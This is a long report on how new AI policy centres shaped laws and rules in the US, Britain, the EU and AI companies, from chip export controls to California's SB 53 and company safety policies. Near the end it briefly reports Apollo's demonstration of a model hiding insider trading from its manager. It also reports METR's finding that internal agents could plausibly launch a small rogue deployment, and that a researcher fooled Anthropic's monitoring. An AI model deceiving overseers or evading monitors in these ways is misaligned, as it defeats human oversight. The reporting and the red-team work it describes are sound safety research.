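Only the first two cases have a value in dollars. For rice, Open Philanthropy supposed that news of Japan's plan had ended the highest prices two weeks early. The world produces about 500 million tonnes of rice a year, or about 20 million in two weeks, and prices were about $150 a tonne too high, so consumers would have saved $3 billion. Open Philanthropy lowered this to nearer $1 billion, since most rice never reaches the world market and many consumers wouldn't have paid the highest price. It also doubted whether the announcement had affected prices at all. Any gain to consumers was a loss to rice producers, who Open Philanthropy thought were probably richer on average.

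Open Philanthropy left the $30 billion debt reduction that CGD reports out of its calculation for Nigeria. Nigeria had been paying only about $1 billion a year on the debt and paid $12 billion to settle it, so Open Philanthropy didn't consider the deal especially generous. It counted the new money that came in afterwards: about $5 billion a year in foreign investment and at least $1 billion in loans. It assumed that Nigeria would otherwise have waited five years for a similar deal, and valued the new money at 5 per cent of its face value. Six billion dollars a year for five years, multiplied by 5 per cent, is $1.5 billion.

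That one result is exactly ten times CGD's total spending, so the Nigerian deal alone can support the tenfold estimate, but only with the 5 per cent figure, which Open Philanthropy itself called arbitrary. At 2 per cent, the deal was worth $600 million, or four times CGD's spending. At 10 per cent, it was worth 20 times. The calculation also gives CGD all the credit for a deal that Nigeria's finance minister and the creditor governments had to negotiate. If CGD deserves half the credit, the tenfold estimate falls to fivefold.

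A few large successes, even ones chosen from CGD's own list, are enough to establish a minimum, because the $150 million includes the cost of every project that failed. This holds as long as the other projects did no serious harm. Relying on CGD for evidence is a bigger concern than choosing from its list. Todd Moss, who led CGD's work on Nigeria's debt, was one of Open Philanthropy's sources, and CGD's staff reviewed the page before publication. Open Philanthropy openly stated its doubts and called the figure a rough lower bound.

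The estimate is also an average over 15 years, which may differ greatly from what the next grant achieves. CGD expected that an extra $1 million a year in unrestricted funding would lead it to give up about $300,000 in project grants, so its budget would grow by about $700,000. Open Philanthropy thought its own grant would most likely bring little or no benefit to poor people, but gave the money because there was a small chance of a very large benefit.

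### A one-point change in a law's chances

An expected-value calculation sets out this kind of bet in advance. It multiplies each possible result by its probability. For a centre that works on one law, the sum is:

*expected benefit = increase in the law's chance of passing × value of the law × chance that nobody else would have done the work*

Suppose a centre spends $6.5 million a year, the rate AVERI planned, and its work raises a law's chance of passing by one percentage point. The law would be worth $2 billion to the public, and there is a 50 per cent chance that another group would have done the same work just as well. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $2 billion × 0.5, or $10 million, which is $1.54 for each dollar the centre spends. All these inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how the result changes when they do.

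| Assumption changed | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $1.54 |
| The centre adds 0.1 points | $1 million | $0.15 |
| The centre adds 5 points | $50 million | $7.69 |
| The law is worth $500 million | $2.5 million | $0.38 |
| The law is worth $20 billion | $100 million | $15.38 |
| 90 per cent chance that others would have done the work | $2 million | $0.31 |
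| 10 per cent chance that others would have done the work | $18 million | $2.77 |
| All three at their worst | $50,000 | Less than $0.01 |
| All three at their best | $900 million | $138 |

The best case is 18,000 times the worst, and a reasonable person could defend either end of each range, so the calculation is nearly useless for proving that a centre is worth funding. It is more useful for showing what a donor would have to believe to fund one. With the original value and the even chance that others would step in, the centre breaks even if it adds 0.65 points. A donor who doubts it would add that much should look for a more valuable or more neglected law.

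Centres can easily discount twice for what other groups would have done. If a director already allowed for this when estimating the one point, the last term in the formula should be 1. Centres also often leave out time. NTI waited more than four years between its offer and the board's vote. If this centre needs four years to add its one point, it spends $26 million, and the return falls from $1.54 to 38 cents.

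A one-point effect is also too small to observe in practice. In 99 cases out of 100, the law passes or fails just as it would have without the centre, so a year without a victory is very little evidence about whether the estimate was right. To detect the difference between bills with a 30 per cent chance of passing and bills with a 31 per cent chance, researchers would need about 33,000 bills of each kind by the usual statistical standards. A donor who wants evidence sooner can check whether the people who write the law are receiving the centre's work and using it.

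The law may also do harm. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that it brings $2 billion in benefits and a 30 per cent chance that it does $3 billion of damage, perhaps by driving useful products off the market. Its expected value is only $500 million, and the centre again returns 38 cents on the dollar. A centre that opposes the law may think damage much more likely and calculate that blocking it is well worth $6.5 million a year. If each centre shifts the law's chance of passing by one percentage point in its preferred direction, the two centres will spend $13 million a year and leave that chance unchanged.

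## What new centres have changed in American law and government

New centres have helped to write several American laws and rules on AI, most clearly in California. Presidents, governors and legislatures have since revoked or weakened much of that work, and some of it never became law.

The link between a centre and a decision is strong if an official record, or someone with no reason to flatter the centre, connects its work to the text of the decision. It is plausible if the centre had access and its proposals match the result, but other causes could explain the result. It is weak if there is little evidence beyond the centre's agreement with the decision.

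| Decision | Centre or group | Link | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chip-making equipment, 2022 | CSET | Plausible | In force |
| President Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | RAND | Strong | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | IFP and FAI | Plausible for chip tracking, weak for faster permits | Government policy, but not a law |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and another group | Strong | Vetoed |
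| California's SB 53, 2025 | Encode and two other groups | Strong | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | A coalition of 55 organisations | Plausible | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Senate vote against a ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Dozens of groups | Plausible for all of them together, weak for any one | No federal law overrides state AI laws in general |
| More accurate face analysis, 2018 | Founder of the Algorithmic Justice League | Strong | The products improved |
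| Pauses and city bans on face recognition, 2019–2020 | The same researcher and many campaigners | Plausible | Some remain |

### Chip-making equipment

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. CSET had argued for controls on the machines since its first year. Its researchers identified the makers of each type of equipment and found that American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominated the hardest steps of chipmaking. In 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that if these countries withheld the machines, China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies, which could then refuse particular customers. In June 2022 CSET reported that American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify in Chinese military purchasing records.

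The best evidence of CSET's influence is that its staff moved into government. Jason Matheny, its first director, worked on technology and national security at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, led the National Security Council's technology team when the rules came out, and Khan also worked for the council. People who had written or commissioned the research could therefore use it in government. This is still weaker evidence than a draft or an email connecting a CSET paper to a clause in the rules.

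The US government was already moving towards export controls. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to stop the most advanced machines reaching China, and in December 2020 it restricted American sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended tighter controls on equipment, though Matheny was one of its members. The government would probably have imposed some controls without CSET, whose research is more likely to have affected which machines the rules covered.

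The government also departed from CSET's advice. Khan wanted the three countries to act together, but the United States went first and the other two followed in 2023. The ban on the best chips also applied to all of China, a much broader measure than refusing particular customers.

The equipment controls have remained in place through a change of president, but the chip controls have been less stable. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

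### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also required agencies to set standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus.

That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft the order. Its evidence included a recording of an internal meeting at which a RAND researcher told colleagues that the National Security Council and the defence and homeland security departments had asked RAND for several analyses of catastrophic risks from AI. Staff can exaggerate their importance when talking to colleagues, but they have less reason to do so than when reporting to a donor. RAND is an old centre, but its role shows what new money can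 achieve inside one, and why critics accused its donors of steering it.

The request for analysis shows that officials used RAND's work, but also that they were worried about catastrophic risks before RAND delivered it. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and the leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's CyberAI programme, was working on AI at the White House. The White House would very likely have issued some kind of order without RAND, but the reporting rule might have been vaguer.

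President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finished it. The government's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the same effort, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Legislators in California and New York also kept the figure of 10²⁶ operations from the order, using it to decide which models their laws should cover.

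### Two centres and the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, after more than 10,000 people and organisations had responded to a request for ideas. The plan recommends over 90 actions, including faster permits for data centres and power supplies, and better enforcement of export controls. IFP and FAI had both argued for these measures.

The government took so many actions that almost any centre with a long list of proposals could find a few that matched. Faster permits are especially weak evidence of influence because AI companies, power companies and the president all wanted them.

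The plan's clause on chip tracking is better evidence, because industry lobbying doesn't explain it well. Under the plan, officials were to explore ways of checking where advanced chips are, so that a chip sold to Malaysia, for example, could not end up in China unnoticed. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, had little reason to want this and has criticised proposals to require it. Tim Fist, who runs IFP's work on emerging technology, had co-written a report at the Center for a New American Security, an older think tank, on building such controls into chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another new centre, published a detailed paper on location checks in 2024, and members of Congress introduced a bill on the subject two months before the plan. IFP was therefore one of several possible sources for the idea.

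Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan at the White House, joined FAI only after the plan was out, so his move doesn't show that FAI influenced it. The move does suggest that he and FAI agreed, possibly for years.

The plan consists mostly of instructions to agencies and creates few duties for companies. The government would need a new rule or law to make a chipmaker track its products.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

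The clearest link between new groups and a law is in California, where an outside organisation can officially sponsor a bill. The sponsor usually proposes the idea, helps to write the text and lobbies for it, and the legislature names the sponsor in its analyses of the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024.

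The bill would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, make sure they could shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress opposed it. Wiener dropped a plan for a new state agency and weakened other parts, and the legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

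Newsom then asked a group of experts how California should regulate advanced AI. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener put these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by the Secure AI Project.

The experts' report and softer opposition from companies also explain much of SB 53, which one company, Anthropic, endorsed. But Newsom commissioned the report when he vetoed SB 1047, the sponsors' first bill. Without that bill, California would probably have had no such report in 2025, and a law like SB 53 would have come later or not at all.

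A great deal disappeared between the two bills, and New York's law shrank in a similar way:

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, after the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Write a safety plan; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
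| Shutdown | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training, 30 per cent for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

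An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed them before the final vote. The largest AI companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so the law's main additions are penalties for breaking them, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A $1 million fine is tiny for the companies subject to the strictest duties, which have revenue above $500 million.

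SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Legislators in other states can copy it, which is one way a small group's work can spread.

### New York's changes before signature

Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes took the RAISE Act through New York's legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it in the new year. The agreement replaced much of the bill's text with wording close to SB 53, removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. The state also gained an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies the law covers.

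Members of the coalition behind New York's bill can't easily show that their support changed a vote, because Bores, a computer scientist, was already committed to the bill, and the industry pressed Hochul to weaken it. California's SB 53 had the strongest influence on the final text, so its sponsors, including Encode, indirectly influenced New York's law. That law was still weaker than the bill New York's legislature had passed.

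### The 99 to 1 vote and later attempts to override the states

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead made some federal money for broadband depend on states not regulating AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that condition.

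Encode, Common Sense Media, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and many others campaigned against the ban. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general of both parties, who had much more influence over Republican senators, signed separate letters against it. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator whose amendment removed the ban, wanted to protect Tennessee's law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. Two days before the amendment, she had nearly accepted a five-year version of the ban. The centres helped to organise the opposition and supply its arguments, but the ban would very probably still have failed if any one of them had not taken part.

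The opposition was also smaller than the vote suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed and the ban was sure to lose, its supporters had no reason to be on the losing side. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it.

Republican leaders were promoting similar language again by November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt failed too, and the president turned to his own powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three steps:

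- In December 2025, an executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, reviving a condition much like the one the Senate had just rejected.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

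None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-society centre older than the new AI centres, has argued at each step that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

States can still back away from their AI laws without losing in court. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the change removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Colorado's governor had been uneasy about the original law since signing it.

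In Congress, the main proposal has changed considerably in six months. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the first version in June, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to have independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AVERI, which had launched six months earlier, may welcome the audits, but SB 1047 already included an audit requirement in 2024, so the timing is weak evidence of AVERI's influence.

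The bill as introduced would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover or once tried to cover. On 19 November Trahan called instead for a federal minimum that would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast points out that someone would still have to decide which law was more protective.

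*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. The centres that defended state laws have therefore gained at least 17 months since the Senate vote. California enacted SB 53 during that time, and passing the law would have been much harder to justify if the state couldn't enforce it.

### Face recognition after *Gender Shades*

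Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 to campaign against bias in software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified lighter-skinned men less than 1 per cent of the time and darker-skinned women between 21 and 35 per cent of the time.

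In a second study, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products a few months later and also tested Amazon's and Kairos's, which the first study had not covered. The first three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, which might have been improving too. But it is much better evidence than most centres can offer, and IBM and Microsoft had responded directly to the first study.

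The link to rules on police use of face recognition is less certain. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what police want to do. In December 2019, a large study by the government's standards agency tested matching and found that many programs produced far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. San Francisco had already banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in May 2019, after a campaign in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) played a large part. Boston followed in June 2020, and its councillors cited the errors on darker faces.

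That same month, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon stopped selling its product to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would wait for a federal law before selling to them. All three acted between 14 and 17 days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and more than two years after *Gender Shades*. The murder and the protests that followed explain the timing. The research helps to explain why companies that wanted to respond chose face recognition, since the industry already knew its faults. This fits Kingdon's theory, because the case against the technology had been made before events created an opportunity to act on it.

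The pauses and bans have had mixed success:

- Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft has kept its restriction on American police. Congress never passed the law that Microsoft said it was waiting for.
- IBM won a British government contract in 2023 for a system that includes face matching, which campaigners called a breach of its promise. IBM disagreed.
- San Francisco and Boston have kept their bans, though San Francisco officers have got round theirs by asking other police forces to run searches.
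- New Orleans banned its police from using face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for some crimes in 2022. Virginia loosened its own near-ban the same year.

Police elsewhere could still buy from other companies, such as Clearview AI. The focus on errors also hurt campaigners who wanted a permanent ban. A company can fix an inaccurate product and then argue that there is no longer a reason to ban it, even if the real objection is to the police tracking people at all.

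### Election money and the centres' budgets

Political spending on AI is now far larger than the centres' budgets. Most of it goes through super PACs, American political funds that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The table compares this spending with AVERI's planned budget of $6.5 million a year.

| | Sum | Years of AVERI's planned spending |
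|---|---|---|
| CSET's founding grant, per year | $11 million | 1.7 |
| GovAI's spending in 2025 | $11.9 million | 1.8 |
| Both AI networks' spending on one New York primary | $21.3 million | 3.3 |
| Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | 6.2 |
| AI super PACs' spending on seats in Congress, 2025–2026 | $79 million | 12 |
| Leading the Future's fund at its launch | About $100 million | 15 |

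Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising and doesn't have to name its donors, as Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

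Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that two former members of Congress set up to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift in February and said the group would support transparency rules, export controls on chips and narrow rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group would also oppose overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger protections. CSET and the sponsors of SB 53 had worked for some of the same policies with far less money. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which the group is not allowed to use to influence elections, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026).

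A third group, Innovation Council Action, shows why pledged spending is a poor measure of power. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reported that it planned to spend more than $100 million on candidates who shared President Trump's wish for less regulation. But Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that the group had set up a super PAC and dissolved it without raising or spending anything. According to the same Fox News article, a separate Meta-backed super PAC was expected to spend about $65 million, mainly on state races.

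The most expensive contest over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in which Bores ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's count. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total a little lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second, so Leading the Future could claim to have beaten an author of the RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on AI.

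After that, the industry mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that, just before the general election, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The competitive race they spent the most on was for the Senate in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham. Stan put their spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

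Super PACs can make their record look better than it is by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives as the clearest example Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 92 per cent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A think tank overstates its record in the same way when it takes credit for a law Congress was already going to pass.

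*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Republicans with money from either AI network generally lost the closest races, so the results don't show that voters preferred one side's AI policy to the other's. Public First spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in an Alabama primary, but he lost in November. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman, who lost. Many of the voters who turned against AI were angry about data centres and jobs, which the safety centres had done relatively little work on.

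The elections still matter to the centres because they change who runs the committees. From January a Democratic House will decide what happens to the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan, who wants stronger state laws to survive, will be in the majority. Some of the political money is also going into the kind of work the centres do. Innovation Council Action registered a lobbyist in late October. Public First Action has started a $15 million project to win Republican support for AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. That is more than GovAI spent in all of 2025.

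## What new centres have changed in Britain, the European Union and AI companies

In the year from September 2023, Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI, a broad AI law came into force in the European Union, and AI companies began to publish safety policies. New centres contributed to all three, though more often to the details than to the decision to act. The table grades the centres' links to these changes in the same way as for American decisions.

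| Decision | Centre or group | Link | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Safety Summit, 2023 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Ada Lovelace Institute | Weak | Later summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute, 2023 | GovAI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Apollo Research, METR | Plausible for its creation, strong for its early work | Running under a new name, with no legal power to demand access to models |
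| Britain's call for rules on human control, 2026 | Several possible | Weak for any one | A proposal for the G20 in 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | Future of Life Institute, The Future Society | Plausible | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | GovAI and others | Strong | Voluntary; Meta refused to sign |
| Company safety policies, from 2023 | METR | Strong | Common, but with weaker promises to pause |
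| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | METR, Apollo Research | Plausible | Under way at Anthropic; short pilots at OpenAI |

### Britain's summit and its testing institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023, a global summit in June and a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI) in October, a few days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. In August the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, and CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers. The guide came too late to have caused the taskforce or the summit. It could have influenced AISI, but so could the Tony Blair Institute, a much larger think tank that had proposed a national AI laboratory in June.

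The British government's adoption of the term "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general models, is slightly better evidence that CLTR and GovAI had influence. In July 2023 researchers from both centres, with staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published a paper on regulating frontier AI. In September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. However, four companies had launched a Frontier Model Forum in July, so officials could have picked up the word "frontier" from them.

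There is much better evidence for what happened after the taskforce was set up. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired it, wrote that when he arrived in June the department had just one full-time researcher on advanced AI. He filled the gap partly with new non-profits, including ARC Evals, which later became METR. Apollo Research, which was only months old, built a demonstration for the summit in which a language model playing a stock trader under pressure acted on an inside tip and then hid this from its manager (Apollo Research (2024)). Jade Leung, who had helped to set up GovAI before working at OpenAI, became AISI's chief technology officer. By late 2025 she was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to GovAI.

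Sunak wanted an institute for other reasons. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* reports that Sunak's speech announcing the institute cited warnings from the intelligence services about biochemical weapons, cyber-attacks and, in extreme cases, loss of control. In *Our First Year*, AISI's leaders, Ilott and Leung, also recalled warnings from Britain's cyber agency and from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Sunak had met Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2023. Without the new centres, he would probably still have set up some kind of testing body, but it would have started more slowly.

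Twenty-eight countries issued a declaration at the summit. Eleven countries and the leading companies also agreed to work together on safety evaluations, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. Afterwards, CLTR welcomed the institute but warned that nobody could yet confidently test AI systems for the full range of risks.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had less success, although it too attended the summit. It wanted binding rules and more attention to harms from AI already in use, and published 18 recommendations for British regulation in July 2023. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, told Sunak the event was a missed opportunity because it left out the people AI affected most. The government kept testing voluntary, and Britain still has no general AI law. In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and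 said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. No public evidence connects the proposals to any one centre's work. AVERI wants independent checks, but so do many others. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians by the end of 2025 to support binding rules on the most powerful systems, which may have made the call politically easier. Leung's career also suggests that GovAI could have had an indirect influence. But the year's accidents with AI agents, and calls from company leaders for a slower pace, could explain the speech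 without any influence from these organisations.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and mostly did not cover models with no fixed purpose. That August the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told the Commission that the draft did not deal properly with increasingly general systems. The member states' governments began adding clauses on such systems a few months later.

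FLI had its most visible effect in March 2023, when it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the act replied in a letter. They disagreed with FLI's more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for very powerful AI. The Future Society, a non-profit with staff in Brussels, proposed stricter duties for more capable models. The final act has two tiers of duties. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

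The legislators' letter is strong evidence that FLI had their attention, but it is only plausible that FLI changed the law. ChatGPT had also made the gap in the draft obvious, and AI Now and other critics of the industry, who disagreed with FLI about extreme risks, also campaigned to include general-purpose models. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. Parliament's negotiators refused, and the binding duties stayed in the law.

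Industry had far more access than the centres. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society had 12 and academics had one. The companies still didn't win every argument, because the Commission was only one of three institutions that had to agree.

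European Digital Rights, Access Now and similar groups put most of their effort into other parts of the act. They helped win a requirement that public bodies and some companies assess how certain high-risk systems affect people's rights. They failed to get a complete ban on police use of live face recognition.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their duties on general-purpose models. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, but independent experts wrote the text. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Daniel Privitera, who founded the KIRA Center, a small think tank in Berlin. Their formal role makes the link between their centres and the code strong, although outsiders cannot easily tell which clauses they changed. METR also gives technical assistance to the EU's new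 AI Office, and GovAI staff have advised the Commission's research service on the AI Act's scope.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, found that companies providing AI models got separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could do little more than send written comments and vote on one another's questions during large online meetings.

The final text of the code suited the safety centres better than the digital-rights groups. Companies whose models pose a systemic risk must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights are not on the compulsory list. The code also requires these companies to give external evaluators free access to test their models, as Kahn reported, except in cases such as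 when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them from August 2026. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. That November it proposed to postpone the part of the act that the digital-rights groups had worked on hardest, its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Those rules had been due in August 2026. In May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

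### METR's proposal and the companies' safety policies

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, and became independent in December 2023. Three months earlier, according to its list of publications, it had set out the components of a "responsible scaling policy". Under such a policy, a company specifies in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections each would require. It tests for those abilities during development and pauses if a model reaches one before the protections are ready.

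Anthropic published the first such policy a week before METR published its explanation, and thanked METR for originating the framework that had inspired its approach. Companies like to be associated with a respected evaluator, but Anthropic could have kept the credit for itself, so the acknowledgement is strong evidence of METR's influence. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By February 2025, METR also listed policies from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

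Governments did much to spread the idea. Britain asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to write frameworks of this kind. California's SB 53 and the EU code have since made this voluntary practice nearly a legal requirement for the largest developers.

The promise to pause has not lasted as well. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Researchers at GovAI, which also advises companies on their frameworks, criticised policies that let companies lower their protections in this way. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It now publishes regular risk reports, and METR reviews parts of them. METR therefore still influences how companies assess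 danger, but has less influence over what they must do about it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. It came much closer to that role in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement.

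METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how, as part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort.

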